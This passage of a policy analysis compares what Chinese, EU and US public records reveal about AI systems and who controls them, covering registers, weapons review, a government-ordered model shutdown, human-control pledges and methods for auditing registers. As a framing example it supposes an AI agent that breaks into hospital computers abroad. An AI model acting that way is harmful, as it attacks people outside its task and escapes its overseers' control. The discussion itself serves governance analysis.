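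The public record has changed less. In its notice for September and October 2026, the CAC said that one of the 133 new services offered humanlike interaction and three ran on phones. Sina's *上线在即？Apple智能完成生成式人工智能服务备案* (2026) reported that the CAC had begun marking on-phone services separately that summer, when it listed seven, including Apple's, Huawei's, Xiaomi's and Samsung's. These labels show a foreign reader which new kinds of product concern the regulator, but not what the assessments found.

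The same notice requires providers to display the name and number of the filed or registered model behind each generative AI product, either prominently or on its details page, so readers can link a product to an entry. Labelling rules in force since September 2025 also require AI-generated files to carry hidden data identifying the provider by name or code. A separate draft from April 2026 on "digital virtual humans", such as AI presenters, would require a visible label for as long as the figure is on screen.

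China's rules on ethics review, which took effect in spring 2026, cover AI work that the CAC's lists leave out. They apply to universities, research institutes, medical institutions and companies that carry out AI work, whether or not the public uses the result. These bodies must set up ethics committees, register them on a national platform and report to it every year. Outside experts must also review three kinds of project, including highly autonomous decision systems for safety-sensitive settings. The Chinese state is starting to collect records on AI research as well as AI products. A foreign government can learn from the rules that these records should exist, and could ask for them by name in a negotiation.

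## What the EU database of high-risk AI systems shows

The European Union has designed a register that would give the public much more information about each AI system than the Chinese lists do. The AI Act, an EU law in force since August 2024, requires companies to register their systems before selling them for sensitive uses in areas such as schools, policing and the management of workers. But the register is not open yet, and Henning (2026) reported in July, in *EU's high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027*, that the European Commission, the EU's executive, would set it up only in the second half of 2027. Until then, a foreign analyst can study the law and the register's list of data fields, but should not expect any entries.

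### Who has to register

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows the rules after this year's changes. Under Article 49, a provider (the company that markets a system under its own name) must register itself and the system before launching it for a high-risk use listed in Annex III. It must also register if it concludes that its system falls within one of the listed areas but is not high-risk.

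Public bodies have to register their use of a high-risk system, but private firms do not. The database would therefore show that a public job centre uses a piece of hiring software, but not that a supermarket chain does.

The Act also counts AI as high-risk when it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as medical devices. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that only systems listed in Annex III have to be registered, so these are not in the database. Annex III does include safety software for road traffic and for water, gas, heating and electricity supplies, but providers register it in national databases. Article 49 contains no rule on whether the public may read those databases.

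The registration requirement applies regardless of a provider's nationality, so a company in Shenzhen or Seattle that sells a hiring tool in Europe has to register it just as a company in Lyon does. American and Chinese officials could therefore use the database to learn which of each other's firms sell high-risk AI in Europe.

### One hiring tool, field by field

A company in Lyon that sold software to read CVs and rank applicants would have to enter into the database the information listed in Annex VIII of the EU AI Act.

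| Field | What the company might enter | What a foreign reader could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Contact details of the provider and anyone acting for it | The company's name and address in Lyon | Confirm that the company exists |
| Trade name and any other identifying reference | Product name and version number | Match the entry to the product on sale |
| Intended purpose, components and functions | "Ranks applicants for office jobs" | Compare it with the company's advertising |
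| Data used and operating logic | "Scores CVs against the job description" | Very little |
| Status | On the market, withdrawn or recalled | Notice when a product disappears |
| Outside assessor's certificate, with a scanned copy | Nothing | See that no outside body has certified the tool |
| Member states where it is available | France, Belgium, Spain | Look for customers there |
| EU declaration of conformity | A signed statement that the tool meets the Act's requirements | Hold the company to the claim |
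| Instructions for use | The manual for employers | Learn how the tool is supposed to work |
| Web link (optional) | The product's website | Look for further documents |

A company could fill in several of these fields truthfully without revealing much. The Act asks only for a "basic and concise" description of the data and operating logic, so an entry could be as uninformative as Weibo's formula for its hot-search list. The instructions for use will probably be more informative, because employers have to work with them and would complain if they were wrong.

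In the declaration of conformity, the company states that its tool meets the Act's requirements and takes legal responsibility for that statement. The declaration therefore identifies who is making the claim more clearly than a Chinese algorithm entry does. But the test results behind the claim are in the company's technical documentation, which is not public, though regulators can demand it.

The certificate fields in a hiring tool's entry would be empty because providers of these tools assess their own products, a procedure the Act calls internal control. For biometric systems, such as face recognition, the Commission says the provider also needs a certificate from a notified body, an outside organisation authorised to assess products. A foreign reader should give an entry for a biometric system more weight than one for a hiring tool.

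If a public job centre used the Lyon company's software, it would add its own entry to the database with a link to the company's. The entry would include summaries of the job centre's assessment of how the software affects fundamental rights and, where the law requires one, its data-protection assessment. A reader could then compare two accounts of the same product by organisations with different interests.

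Providers must keep their entries up to date, which should prevent some of the confusion caused when one Chinese filing covers several DeepSeek models. But a system that keeps learning after launch can change without a new assessment if the provider planned the changes and described them in its original documentation. The public entry would not show how much the system had changed since the provider first assessed it.

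### What the public cannot see

The database lists high-risk systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control in a secure section. Only the Commission and the national authorities that supervise these systems may read it, so foreign governments and journalists have no access. The national authorities are either data-protection authorities or bodies that meet the same legal conditions.

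The restricted entries are also shorter than the public ones. An entry for software that helps border officers assess visa applications would list the provider, the product, its purpose, its status and the countries where it is available. It would leave out how the software works, any outside certificate, the declaration of conformity and the instructions. A police force that registers its use of a system does not have to summarise its impact assessments in its entry.

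An analyst who finds no border-control systems in the public section can't tell from this whether European border forces use AI. Articles 49 and 71, which govern the database, do not require the Commission to publish even the number of restricted entries. The Commission could probably release that number to reassure a foreign government without exposing any particular system.

Military systems are not in the restricted section either. Article 2(3) excludes any system that an organisation, even a private contractor, sells or uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. In a negotiation, the Commission could in principle ask EU lawmakers for permission to share the police entries, but it would have no military entries to share. A foreign government would have to ask individual member states, such as France or Germany, for any records they keep of military systems.

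Because the word "exclusively" limits the exemption, the Lyon company would still need an entry for its ranking software if it sold the software to civilian employers as well as to an army. A foreign analyst could then learn that a defence supplier has a certain kind of product, though probably not that the army had bought it.

The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a system reaches the market. Companies that test unfinished high-risk systems in real conditions must register the tests, but only regulators and the Commission can read those entries unless the company agrees to publish them.

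### General-purpose models

The database does not cover what the Act calls general-purpose models, the large models behind chatbots that can do many different tasks. The Act has separate rules for these. A company that builds a hiring tool on such a model has to register the tool, but the database has no field for the model it used. China is stricter on this point because it requires products to display their filed model.

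The Act imposes extra duties on general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable ones. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing this threshold or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, including after an alert from its scientific panel.

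Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of the models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The article sets no deadline for the first list and does not specify what an entry must contain, so a list of names alone might satisfy it.

A model's presence on the list would suggest that its training passed the threshold, but would not prove it, because the Commission can designate smaller models. Its absence would be harder to interpret, because the model might be too small, or its provider might have won an exception or might not offer it in Europe.

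An analyst comparing European, American and Chinese models would learn more from the technical documentation, which must include the number of parameters, the computation used in training and the known or estimated energy consumption. Providers give this documentation on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The public receives only a summary of the training content.

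### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the final text on EUR-Lex, the EU's official law website, the main duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Lawmakers gave late technical standards as one reason for the delay. A company that follows an official EU standard is legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. If many of the others are late again, the first declarations of conformity in the database will rest largely on each company's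 own reading of the law.

The European Commission proposed to stop requiring providers to register if they judge that their own system is not high-risk. Travers Smith's *EU agrees to delay key AI Act compliance deadlines* gives the example of a system that performs only a narrow procedural task. The Commission described the change as reducing the registration burden. According to IAPP's *A view from Brussels*, industry largely welcomed the idea, while civil society groups and some legislators warned that it could become a loophole.

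As critics wanted, providers who claim the exemption must still register, but the final regulation removes two fields from their form. They no longer have to summarise why they consider the system not to be high-risk, or list the member states where it is available. They still have to give the system's name, purpose and status, and the legal condition under which they claim the exemption.

Suppose the Lyon company also sells a program that puts CVs into a standard layout, and claims that this is a narrow procedural task. A foreign reader could compare the claim with the program's stated purpose, and would easily see a mismatch if that purpose were to rank applicants. But a company that had chosen its words carefully would no longer have to defend its claim in public.

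*The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* reproduces the lawmakers' explanation that registration of these systems is "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". The provider must still document the full reasoning behind its assessment before launch, and national authorities can ask to see it.

Keeping these entries makes the database much more useful to outsiders. An analyst who finds a hiring product missing from it will have more reason to suspect that the provider ignored the law, because a provider that claimed the exemption should still be listed. Analysts will also be able to count how many providers in each sector claim the exemption. If 80 per cent of those selling hiring software did so, that would be a reason to look more closely, although many of the products might really be simple tools.

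### Whether companies must register already

The Omnibus created some legal confusion about when registration starts, because it postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 71* page places registration in Section 5, which kept its original date of 2 August 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including business registration requirement for Annex III high-risk AI systems* therefore describes the duty as formally applicable from that day. Companies might still have had to register by then, as Henning noted, even though the database did not exist.

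There are good arguments against this reading. The rules in Section 1 that classify a system as high-risk do not apply to Annex III systems until December 2027. Under Article 111(2), high-risk systems put on the market before then come under the Act only if their designs change significantly afterwards. A company that launches a hiring tool in 2026 therefore probably has no duty to register it yet. The Commission's timetable for the database fits this interpretation, but lawmakers could have avoided the problem by postponing the registration article as well.

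Article 111(2) will also limit what the database contains after it opens. If the Lyon company launches its tool in November 2027 and never significantly changes the design, it may never have to register the tool. A competitor that launches the same kind of tool a month later will have to register it before the first sale. Systems intended for public authorities have a deadline of 2 August 2030, but those sold only to private firms have none.

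Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* quotes a warning from Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, that this gives companies a reason to launch their riskiest systems early. The same rule also encourages them to describe later redesigns as minor. A foreign analyst should therefore be careful with the early totals, because a rapid rise in entries during 2028 might mean that European companies were selling more AI, or only that they were replacing older products.

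### Who checks an entry and what a false one costs

Providers fill in their own entries. According to the Commission's questions page, which appears to belong to a test version of the database, a company proves its identity and then completes an online form for each system. Neither Article 49 nor Article 71 requires an official to test the system or approve its entry before publication.

An EU entry may be weaker evidence that a system was tested than a Chinese generative AI filing, even though it contains much more information. A European company could complete the form for a hiring tool it had barely tested, whereas Chinese officials, if Sheehan is right, test a chatbot before they list it.

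European regulators can check an entry afterwards by demanding the provider's documentation and the data it used to train and test the system. They can also demand the source code, but only if they need it to judge compliance and other checks have proved insufficient. A foreign government has none of these powers, so it has to rely on the regulators to use them or on someone in Europe to notice an error and complain. A rejected job applicant or a competing company might notice a false public entry, but hardly anyone outside government could notice one in the restricted section.

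*Database registration*, an unsigned compliance guide, says that a provider who misclassifies a system to avoid the rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit is about a thousand times the maximum Chinese fine for filing false documents. For firms just above the size of a small or medium-sized enterprise, the Omnibus applies the lower of the two limits.

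How much such a fine deters a company depends on the risk of detection. If a company with €100 million in turnover put that risk at 1 per cent, its expected fine would be at most €150,000, which might be less than the cost of testing the product properly.

Foreign analysts will get some evidence of how strictly the AI Office enforces the rules. The Omnibus gives the office sole responsibility for most AI systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model, and for AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. The office must publish its decisions on breaches in these cases, including the names of the parties and any penalties. The wording also appears to cover decisions to close a case without finding a breach. If it does, analysts could count how often the office investigated and found no breach, which they cannot do for the CAC from the Chinese lists.

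## Published lines of authority over AI in China, the United States and the EU

A foreign government can learn from a register which AI systems exist, but in an emergency it also needs to know who controls them. Suppose an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks by itself, runs on a company's servers in one country and starts breaking into hospital computers in another. The government of the second country needs to reach an official in the first who will answer at night and understand the problem. If that official says the intrusion was an accident and promises it will stop, the second government needs to know whether the rest of the official's government has to honour the promise. It also needs to know who can order the company to shut the agent down.

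A diplomat can take a foreign government's call but cannot give orders to a company, and a regulator who can give those orders may have no authority to speak for the army. A published authority structure can help a foreign government find the right offices before a crisis. At least one rival, the United States, also wants its intelligence services to seek this information. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump told his director of national intelligence to prioritize collecting information on foreign AI, including foreign AI governance and policies that threaten American security.

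An analyst can test a published structure of authority against events, such as who signed an order or who attended a negotiation. The US-China talks on AI are one such test. In May 2026 China's Foreign Ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Lonergan describes a meeting in New York before the September summit between US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice premier He Lifeng, at which American officials proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents. Neither man runs an office that regulates AI models, so a foreign reader who had studied only the two countries' AI rules would probably have expected different negotiators.

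### China

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is a state agency that issues rules and accepts companies' filings. Under a second name, the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, it also serves that commission, a Communist Party body that Xi Jinping chairs. A foreign regulator who calls the CAC therefore reaches people who take instructions from the Party, usually with no public record of those instructions. The link to Xi could make a promise from the CAC's director worth more than one from an ordinary agency head, but the published rules don't show whether the director may make such a promise without first asking the commission.

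Several Chinese ministries share authority over AI. Seven bodies jointly issued the 2023 measures on generative AI, including the ministries responsible for industry, education, science and the police. Each supervises AI within its own area, and the measures allow the "relevant" authorities to suspend a service that breaks the rules. A reader can be fairly sure that some Chinese office could take a public chatbot offline, but may have to guess which one. The app store that removed ChatGPT-related apps in 2023 cited the industry ministry's permit, not the CAC's rules. In the hospital example, the police ministry would also have a good claim to the case, because breaking into computers is a crime.

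If the agent belonged to the armed forces, the published AI rules would not help. Chinese forces answer to the Central Military Commission, which is both a Party body and a state body, and the constitution makes its chairman, Xi, responsible for its work. From this, a rival can identify only who holds the highest authority over the armed forces. China does not appear to have published a procedure naming the officers who must approve an autonomous weapon. This is weak evidence that it has no such procedure, because it publishes few of its internal military regulations on any subject.

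China has published general positions on military AI. Lonergan quotes a 2021 official paper in which China recognised that military uses of AI could worsen "strategic miscalculation" and escalate conflicts. An American negotiator could cite the paper to show that Beijing acknowledges the danger, but could not use it to identify the officer responsible for a stray drone.

### The American review of autonomous weapons

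The United States has published much more about who approves its weapons. The main text is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.

Suppose the US Army wants a small armed drone that circles over an area, finds tanks and attacks them without asking anyone. Before formal development begins, the project needs approval from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. These officials must verify, for instance, that the drone will break off its attack or ask an operator for more input if it cannot finish within the intended time and area. They also need a preliminary legal review and a plan for testing.

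The Army needs a second approval before it can field the drone. For this review, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research chief, and the reviewers look at test results and training as well as design. If the Army later wants to use the drone against a substantially different kind of target, it must repeat both reviews.

Foreign readers can learn a great deal from this. They know which posts hold the power of approval and what the officials in them have to verify, and could ask in a negotiation whether those officials had approved a particular weapon. They can also see how a weapon might avoid the review:

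- If an operator selects each target or a specific group of targets, the weapon counts as semi-autonomous and needs no senior review. The drone could fly the same way in both cases, so an outsider watching it would struggle to tell the difference.
- Some supervised defensive weapons are exempt, such as a ship's system for shooting down a wave of incoming missiles.
- The directive does not cover cyber weapons, however autonomous they are, or unarmed platforms.
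- In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review.

These exceptions are public, which is more than most states offer, but a rival state cannot tell from public records how often the Pentagon uses them. The directive calls for officials to document any decision that a weapon falls within an exemption, so records of their use should exist. But DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that Pentagon officials repeatedly declined that year to say which weapons had gone through the review or would do so.

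The directive also does not require a person to approve each attack. Its central standard is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The 2023 revision grew from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart but imposed no major new limits, Breaking Defense reported. A former official whose office rewrote the original 2012 text recalls in War on the Rocks that many people inside the Pentagon thought it prohibited autonomous weapons, while advocacy groups outside seemed to think the Pentagon was stockpiling them. If American officials misunderstood their own rule for a decade, a Chinese analyst working in translation could easily misunderstand it too.

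### A directive due for replacement

The 2023 directive was still the latest version in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Trump's memorandum of 5 June gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update it and ordered a review every year after that. The Pentagon appears not to have published an update by early December. Foreign readers are therefore relying on the 2023 text and cannot rule out that an unpublished version has already replaced it.

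The memorandum also called for a classified annex, so some of the rules on military and intelligence AI may now be in a document that no rival can read. A foreign government could therefore understand the public text perfectly and still be wrong about who decides.

US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that month about the risks of a rapid rewrite. He asked what would protect troops and allies if the new version shortened testing or left commanders and operators less able to exercise judgement. A foreign government can learn from such letters which US safeguards might be weakened, but it has little evidence of this kind about China.

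The memorandum is clearer about who may not stop a military system. It orders agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that American forces depend on, or significantly change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This followed a dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In January 2026 the Pentagon adopted a policy that suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon took coercive measures against it. A rival state that had relied on a supplier's terms of use to restrain the American military would have had to revise its judgement within weeks.

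The Pentagon is also reorganizing the offices in charge of drones. In mid-2026 Hegseth created the post of manager for unmanned systems, who reports directly to the department's top leadership (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). On 30 September he announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the services' scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. According to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), the Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and wants the command to begin operating by 1 October.

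A new command of this kind needs authorisation from Congress. But the officials setting it up wrote in an internal memo that, if Congress passed no legislation, the secretary could "delegate available authorities as necessary". Outsiders know of the memo only because a reporter obtained a copy. In December 2026, a foreign officer trying to call the American commander responsible for an autonomous drone would have found no permanent commander in the post, and might have had to follow the trade press to learn when one arrived.

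The Senate panel in the *Arms Control Today* report approved its own rules on autonomous weapons. If Congress passed such rules, they would probably reassure a rival more than the directive does, because a secretary cannot change a statute by memo.

### How two American models went offline

The American record on civilian AI was misleading in June 2026. That month Trump signed an executive order that called for a "voluntary framework" giving the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order also disclaimed any licensing requirement. A foreign analyst who read it in the first days of June might well have concluded that no American office could take a finished model off the market.

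On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The ban covered foreign employees of American companies and cyber defenders in partner countries, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). A day later Anthropic suspended both models for everyone. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), summarizing an article by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, explains that Anthropic had no way to check the nationality of so many users.

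The government used export-control law, which regulates the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. According to Lawfare, this was the first time it had enforced such controls to restrict access to an AI model. The Commerce Department had previously applied them to AI mainly by limiting sales of advanced chips. The Biden administration briefly put model weights on the control list, but the Trump administration withdrew that rule in May 2025, so an analyst who searched the list for AI models in early June 2026 would not have found that entry.

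Lawyers disagree about whether the law allowed the order. Rozenshtein considers the export regulations a plausible basis, though it is disputed whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. A Harvard Law Review essay calls the regulations a strained fit. Just Security had argued that the administration could not lawfully set up mandatory licensing without a new law or existing authority from Congress. The Commerce Department relied on an existing statute, which gave it at least an answer to that objection.

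Whether the Commerce Department's order contradicted the president's executive order depends on how one reads his disclaimer about licensing. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) says he had explicitly barred mandatory licensing, which would make the department's action look like a broken commitment. Just Security describes the disclaimer more narrowly, as making clear that the executive order itself created no licensing system. On this reading, the text was correct but was not a complete account of the government's powers. The narrower reading is safer for a foreign analyst, who should check whether older laws still let a government do what it has disclaimed in one document.

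The shutdown was not predictable from the published record, but foreign governments now know that one letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick can take a leading model offline within about a day, and that the company complied before any court had ruled. In the hospital example, an order to cut off foreign users might be close to what the victim's government wanted.

They learned less about when the United States would use this power again. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of trusted organisations to use Mythos 5, writing that "appropriate safeguards" were in place, as Tech Policy Press reported. He lifted the remaining restrictions on both models on 30 June, eighteen days after imposing them. Rozenshtein complains that the government has great power over frontier AI but no coherent legal standard for using it. Without a standard, a rival cannot predict which model the government will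 restrict next, or for how long.

OpenAI's case left even less of a public record. According to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), the company confirmed on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer its new GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations that the government had vetted. An analyst who relied on published orders could have missed this restriction, although for most customers it had the same effect as a ban.

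The people with influence had also changed, in ways no organisation chart would have shown. Axios reported in June that David Sacks, one of the main architects of the administration's AI policy, was stepping back from daily work and that another, Sriram Krishnan, was about to leave. Lutnick, whose department mainly handles trade, was leading meetings on access to advanced models alongside the G7 summit.

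### The unpublished testing framework

The White House says it finished the voluntary framework on 1 August. According to Allen (2026), *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, it has described the framework only in general terms and has not disclosed its contents, participating companies or legal basis. Allen writes for Protect Democracy, a non-profit that requested the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and sued four government offices on 1 September to get them. The group is a party to the dispute, but Conner (2026), *The Many Open Questions*, also wrote in mid-October that the administration had not yet released the framework.

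Conner calls the result a de facto licensing system. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, likewise argues that the framework is voluntary in name only, because companies saw in June what the government could do to them. It is unclear which models the framework covers, who has seen it, and whether a participating company may still share a model with a foreign government. A rival would particularly want to know the last of these, because any plan for two countries to test each other's models would depend on the answer.

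The Chinese public record is clearer than the American one on how the state reviews AI models. An American analyst can look up who must file a chatbot with the CAC and which documents the company must submit, but Washington's procedure for reviewing frontier models is not public. A Chinese analyst can still learn something about it from companies that publicly confirm restrictions, letters published by senators, and memos obtained by reporters, and a judge may yet order the government to release the framework. These sources are irregular, and some have their own agenda, but the American government does not choose what they reveal.

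### The European Union

The EU's AI Act allocates powers in far more detail than any American order. A foreign government worried about a general-purpose model would go to the AI Office, although the European Commission as a whole takes the formal decisions. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine the provider of such a model and require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. For most other AI products, an authority in each member state has the power to act.

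The Act gave all 27 member governments until 2 August 2025 to name these authorities and a single contact point, and many missed the deadline. The Commission must publish a list of the contact points. It is one of the few AI records that outsiders can check for completeness, because they can compare it with the 27 member states. But a listed authority may still have too few staff to answer a call at night or examine a model.

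If China complained that a product from a company in Lyon was dangerous, the French authority could investigate and order the company to fix or withdraw it. If the company did nothing, the authority could ban or restrict the product in France. It would then have to inform the Commission and the other member states, which normally have three months to object. After an objection, the Commission has up to six months to decide whether the French measure was justified. Even if French officials quickly promised China that they would act, China might therefore wait most of a year to learn whether the measure would apply across the EU.

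If the product were a military drone, the Commission would have no power under the Act to stop it. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, so a foreign government would have to contact the French defence ministry.

Europe has not yet had a public test like the one in Washington. The Commission's powers over AI models are only a few months old. Outsiders can read exactly what those powers are, but they have little evidence of how fast the Commission would use them, or whether it would use them against a company that a large member state wanted to protect.

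### Promises of human control

American and Chinese leaders have also made promises about human control. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the American account that Lonergan quotes. In September 2026, the Chinese government affirmed in its account of Xi's meeting with Trump that "AI must be kept under human control". That November, Bessent reported a third promise, an understanding about major military operations.

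| Promise | What it covers | What it leaves open | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | AI that warns of an attack, chooses targets or advises the person deciding | Very little without access to nuclear command systems |
| September 2026 | AI in general | Which systems, which people and how much control | Nothing until both governments define the terms |
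| November 2026, as Bessent described it | The start of major military operations | Which operations are major, and what counts as involvement | Perhaps some orders, long afterwards |

The 2024 statement is the most precise because it covers only one decision. It would rule out a computer that launched missiles by itself, but not a system that gave a president a false warning of incoming missiles, with six minutes to respond. The president would still formally control the decision, but would be relying on the machine for nearly everything he knew.

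Neither government could safely let the other check the promise. An inspector would have to examine the software and communications that carry a launch order, and could learn how to block one. This is perhaps the most severe form of the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe. The statement is also weak evidence by itself. If a state that kept humans in control would endorse it with probability 0.95, and a state that had secretly automated part of the decision would endorse it with probability 0.9, the endorsement would raise an analyst's probability of human control only from 0.5 to 0.51.

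The promise is still credible because leaders have little to gain from giving up the most important decision they could ever make. Most analysts would have expected both leaders to keep that decision for themselves even without a statement. The statement may be more useful inside each government, where an official who opposes a risky automation project can now cite the leader's words.

The 2026 sentence on AI commits the two states to much less, because both could accept it while meaning different things. Under Directive 3000.09, an American drone that selects and attacks targets without further human approval can comply with policy if commanders exercised appropriate judgement in designing and sending it. Trump's memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action when needed. Chinese officials could adopt a stricter meaning for weapons. Lonergan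 notes that China considers AI a risk to the security of the regime and the Party as well as to international security, so they might also have a broader meaning in mind, under which a chatbot that criticised the Party might count as out of control.

The two governments' accounts of the September meeting also use different terms. The Chinese account refers to a dialogue on AI, while the American one refers to a dialogue and a new communication channel on "Super Intelligence", which the White House abbreviates to SI. If an ordinary military drone fired on the wrong ship, Beijing might consider that an AI incident and expect a call, while an American official could decide that no superintelligence was involved and not use the channel.

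## Checking a public register from outside

An analyst can test a rival's public register without the right to enter its offices or read its regulator's files. Most of the work is clerical. The analyst saves copies, notes what the law exempts, and compares names and dates with other lists. Researchers and auditors have checked AI records in the United States and Britain, partly by these methods, and their results give some idea of what a foreign analyst might find.

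### Saving every release

The analyst should save each version of the register on the day it appears, because publishers often overwrite old ones. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem with New York City's Local Law 144. Since July 2023 the law has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission a yearly test for racial and gender bias and post a summary online. Many employers and auditors replaced the old report with the new year's report at the same web address. The team began making permanent copies, but one report still disappeared before they had preserved it properly, and they had to drop it from their data.

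An archive would also settle a discrepancy in the UK government's register of algorithmic tools that public bodies use, published under its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. In July 2025 a minister told Parliament that there were over 70 records (Clark, 2025, *Public Sector*). In November another minister gave the number as "over 36" (Murray, 2025, in an answer also headed *Public Sector*). Someone probably copied the lower number from an old count, because in May the Government Digital Service had announced 36 records, 26 from central government and ten from other bodies, in *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). With dated copies of the register, an analyst could check in minutes whether officials had withdrawn any records.

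Readers of the American inventory of federal AI uses have a similar difficulty, because published counts of it differ. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted 41 agencies in the 2025 edition and a 69 per cent rise in entries. ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* counted 56 agencies and said that entries had more than doubled. The two reports may have compared the new edition with different versions of the old one, and counted agencies differently.

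According to Bit Wise, provincial offices in China announce newly accepted services on their WeChat accounts as they go along, while the national CAC compiles them into its own list only from time to time. An analyst who saves both sets of releases can see how long entries take to reach the national list and whether any never appear there.

### Noting what the rules leave out

Before looking for missing entries, the analyst should list every category that the rules exempt, so as not to mistake an exempt system for a hidden one.

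The American inventory leaves out the Department of Defense, which is exempt from the requirement, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress. It also leaves out parts of the intelligence community and most basic and applied research, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Britain's duty to publish covers government departments and those arm's-length bodies that deal with the public, but only for tools that significantly influence public decisions or interact directly with people. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* also lets officials withhold information that might, for example, prejudice law enforcement or help people game a process.

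These exemptions are public, so an analyst can describe what kinds of systems the register omits, but cannot use the register to estimate how many there are.

### Matching entries to other lists

The next step is to build a second list from sources the regulator does not write. App stores cover consumer products, and model-sharing websites cover the models themselves. Procurement notices name systems public bodies have bought. Companies' annual reports describe products managers want investors to know about, including some they might not want a regulator to notice. Gerchick and colleagues also found that one bias report on an auditor's website sometimes led them to several others by the same auditor.

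Matching is easiest where products display a model name and filing number, as the CAC requires of generative AI apps. An analyst could collect 200 apps and look up the number on each. The analyst should check that the number belongs to the model named beside it, since a careless or dishonest company could display another company's number.

Where there is no number, the analyst has to match by company and product name, which easily leads to mistakes. Trivium China counted roughly 2,000 companies in the Chinese filings, where they appeared under 2,353 different names because large firms file through subsidiaries. A search for "Alibaba" could miss the model filed by its logistics arm, Cainiao.

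Suppose the analyst finds a homework helper in an app store but no entry for it in the register. It may run on a model filed under another company's name, or its application may still be pending at the provincial office. It may also be too new to appear on the national list yet. The analyst should record it as missing only after checking these possibilities.

The outlet 36Kr's count of Chinese models in May 2024 shows how many missing filings such explanations could account for. About 45 per cent of the 305 models were filed, so roughly 168 were not. But 60 of the 305 came from research institutions that may never have meant to offer them to the public. If none of those 60 had filed, the share among the remaining 245 models would be 56 per cent, leaving 108 unfiled. Some of those 108 were probably for companies' internal use, and others were probably waiting for a decision. The count doesn't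 show how many were left after that, and the number could be close to none, so the low share of filed models isn't enough to establish widespread evasion or a very strict regulator.

With saved copies, an analyst can also look for removals and late entries. When an entry disappears, the analyst should check whether the product is still on sale, because if it is, the removal needs an explanation. When an entry appears, the analyst should compare its date with the product's launch date. A year's delay may only mean that the office is slow, but if several late entries each appear a week after a newspaper mentioned the product, the regulator is probably learning about these products from the press.

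### Estimating how much is missing

The same matching gives a rough estimate of the register's coverage, by a method called capture-recapture. Biologists use it to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then make a second catch and see what share of it is marked. Here the register is the first catch and the analyst's own list is the second, so the share of the list that also appears in the register estimates the register's coverage.

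The CAC's list held 1,245 generative AI services at the end of October 2026. The other figures here are invented for illustration. Suppose an analyst finds 200 Chinese services without using the list, and 150 of them turn out to be on it. The list then seems to cover 75 per cent of services, and the estimated total is:

1,245 × 200 / 150 = 1,660

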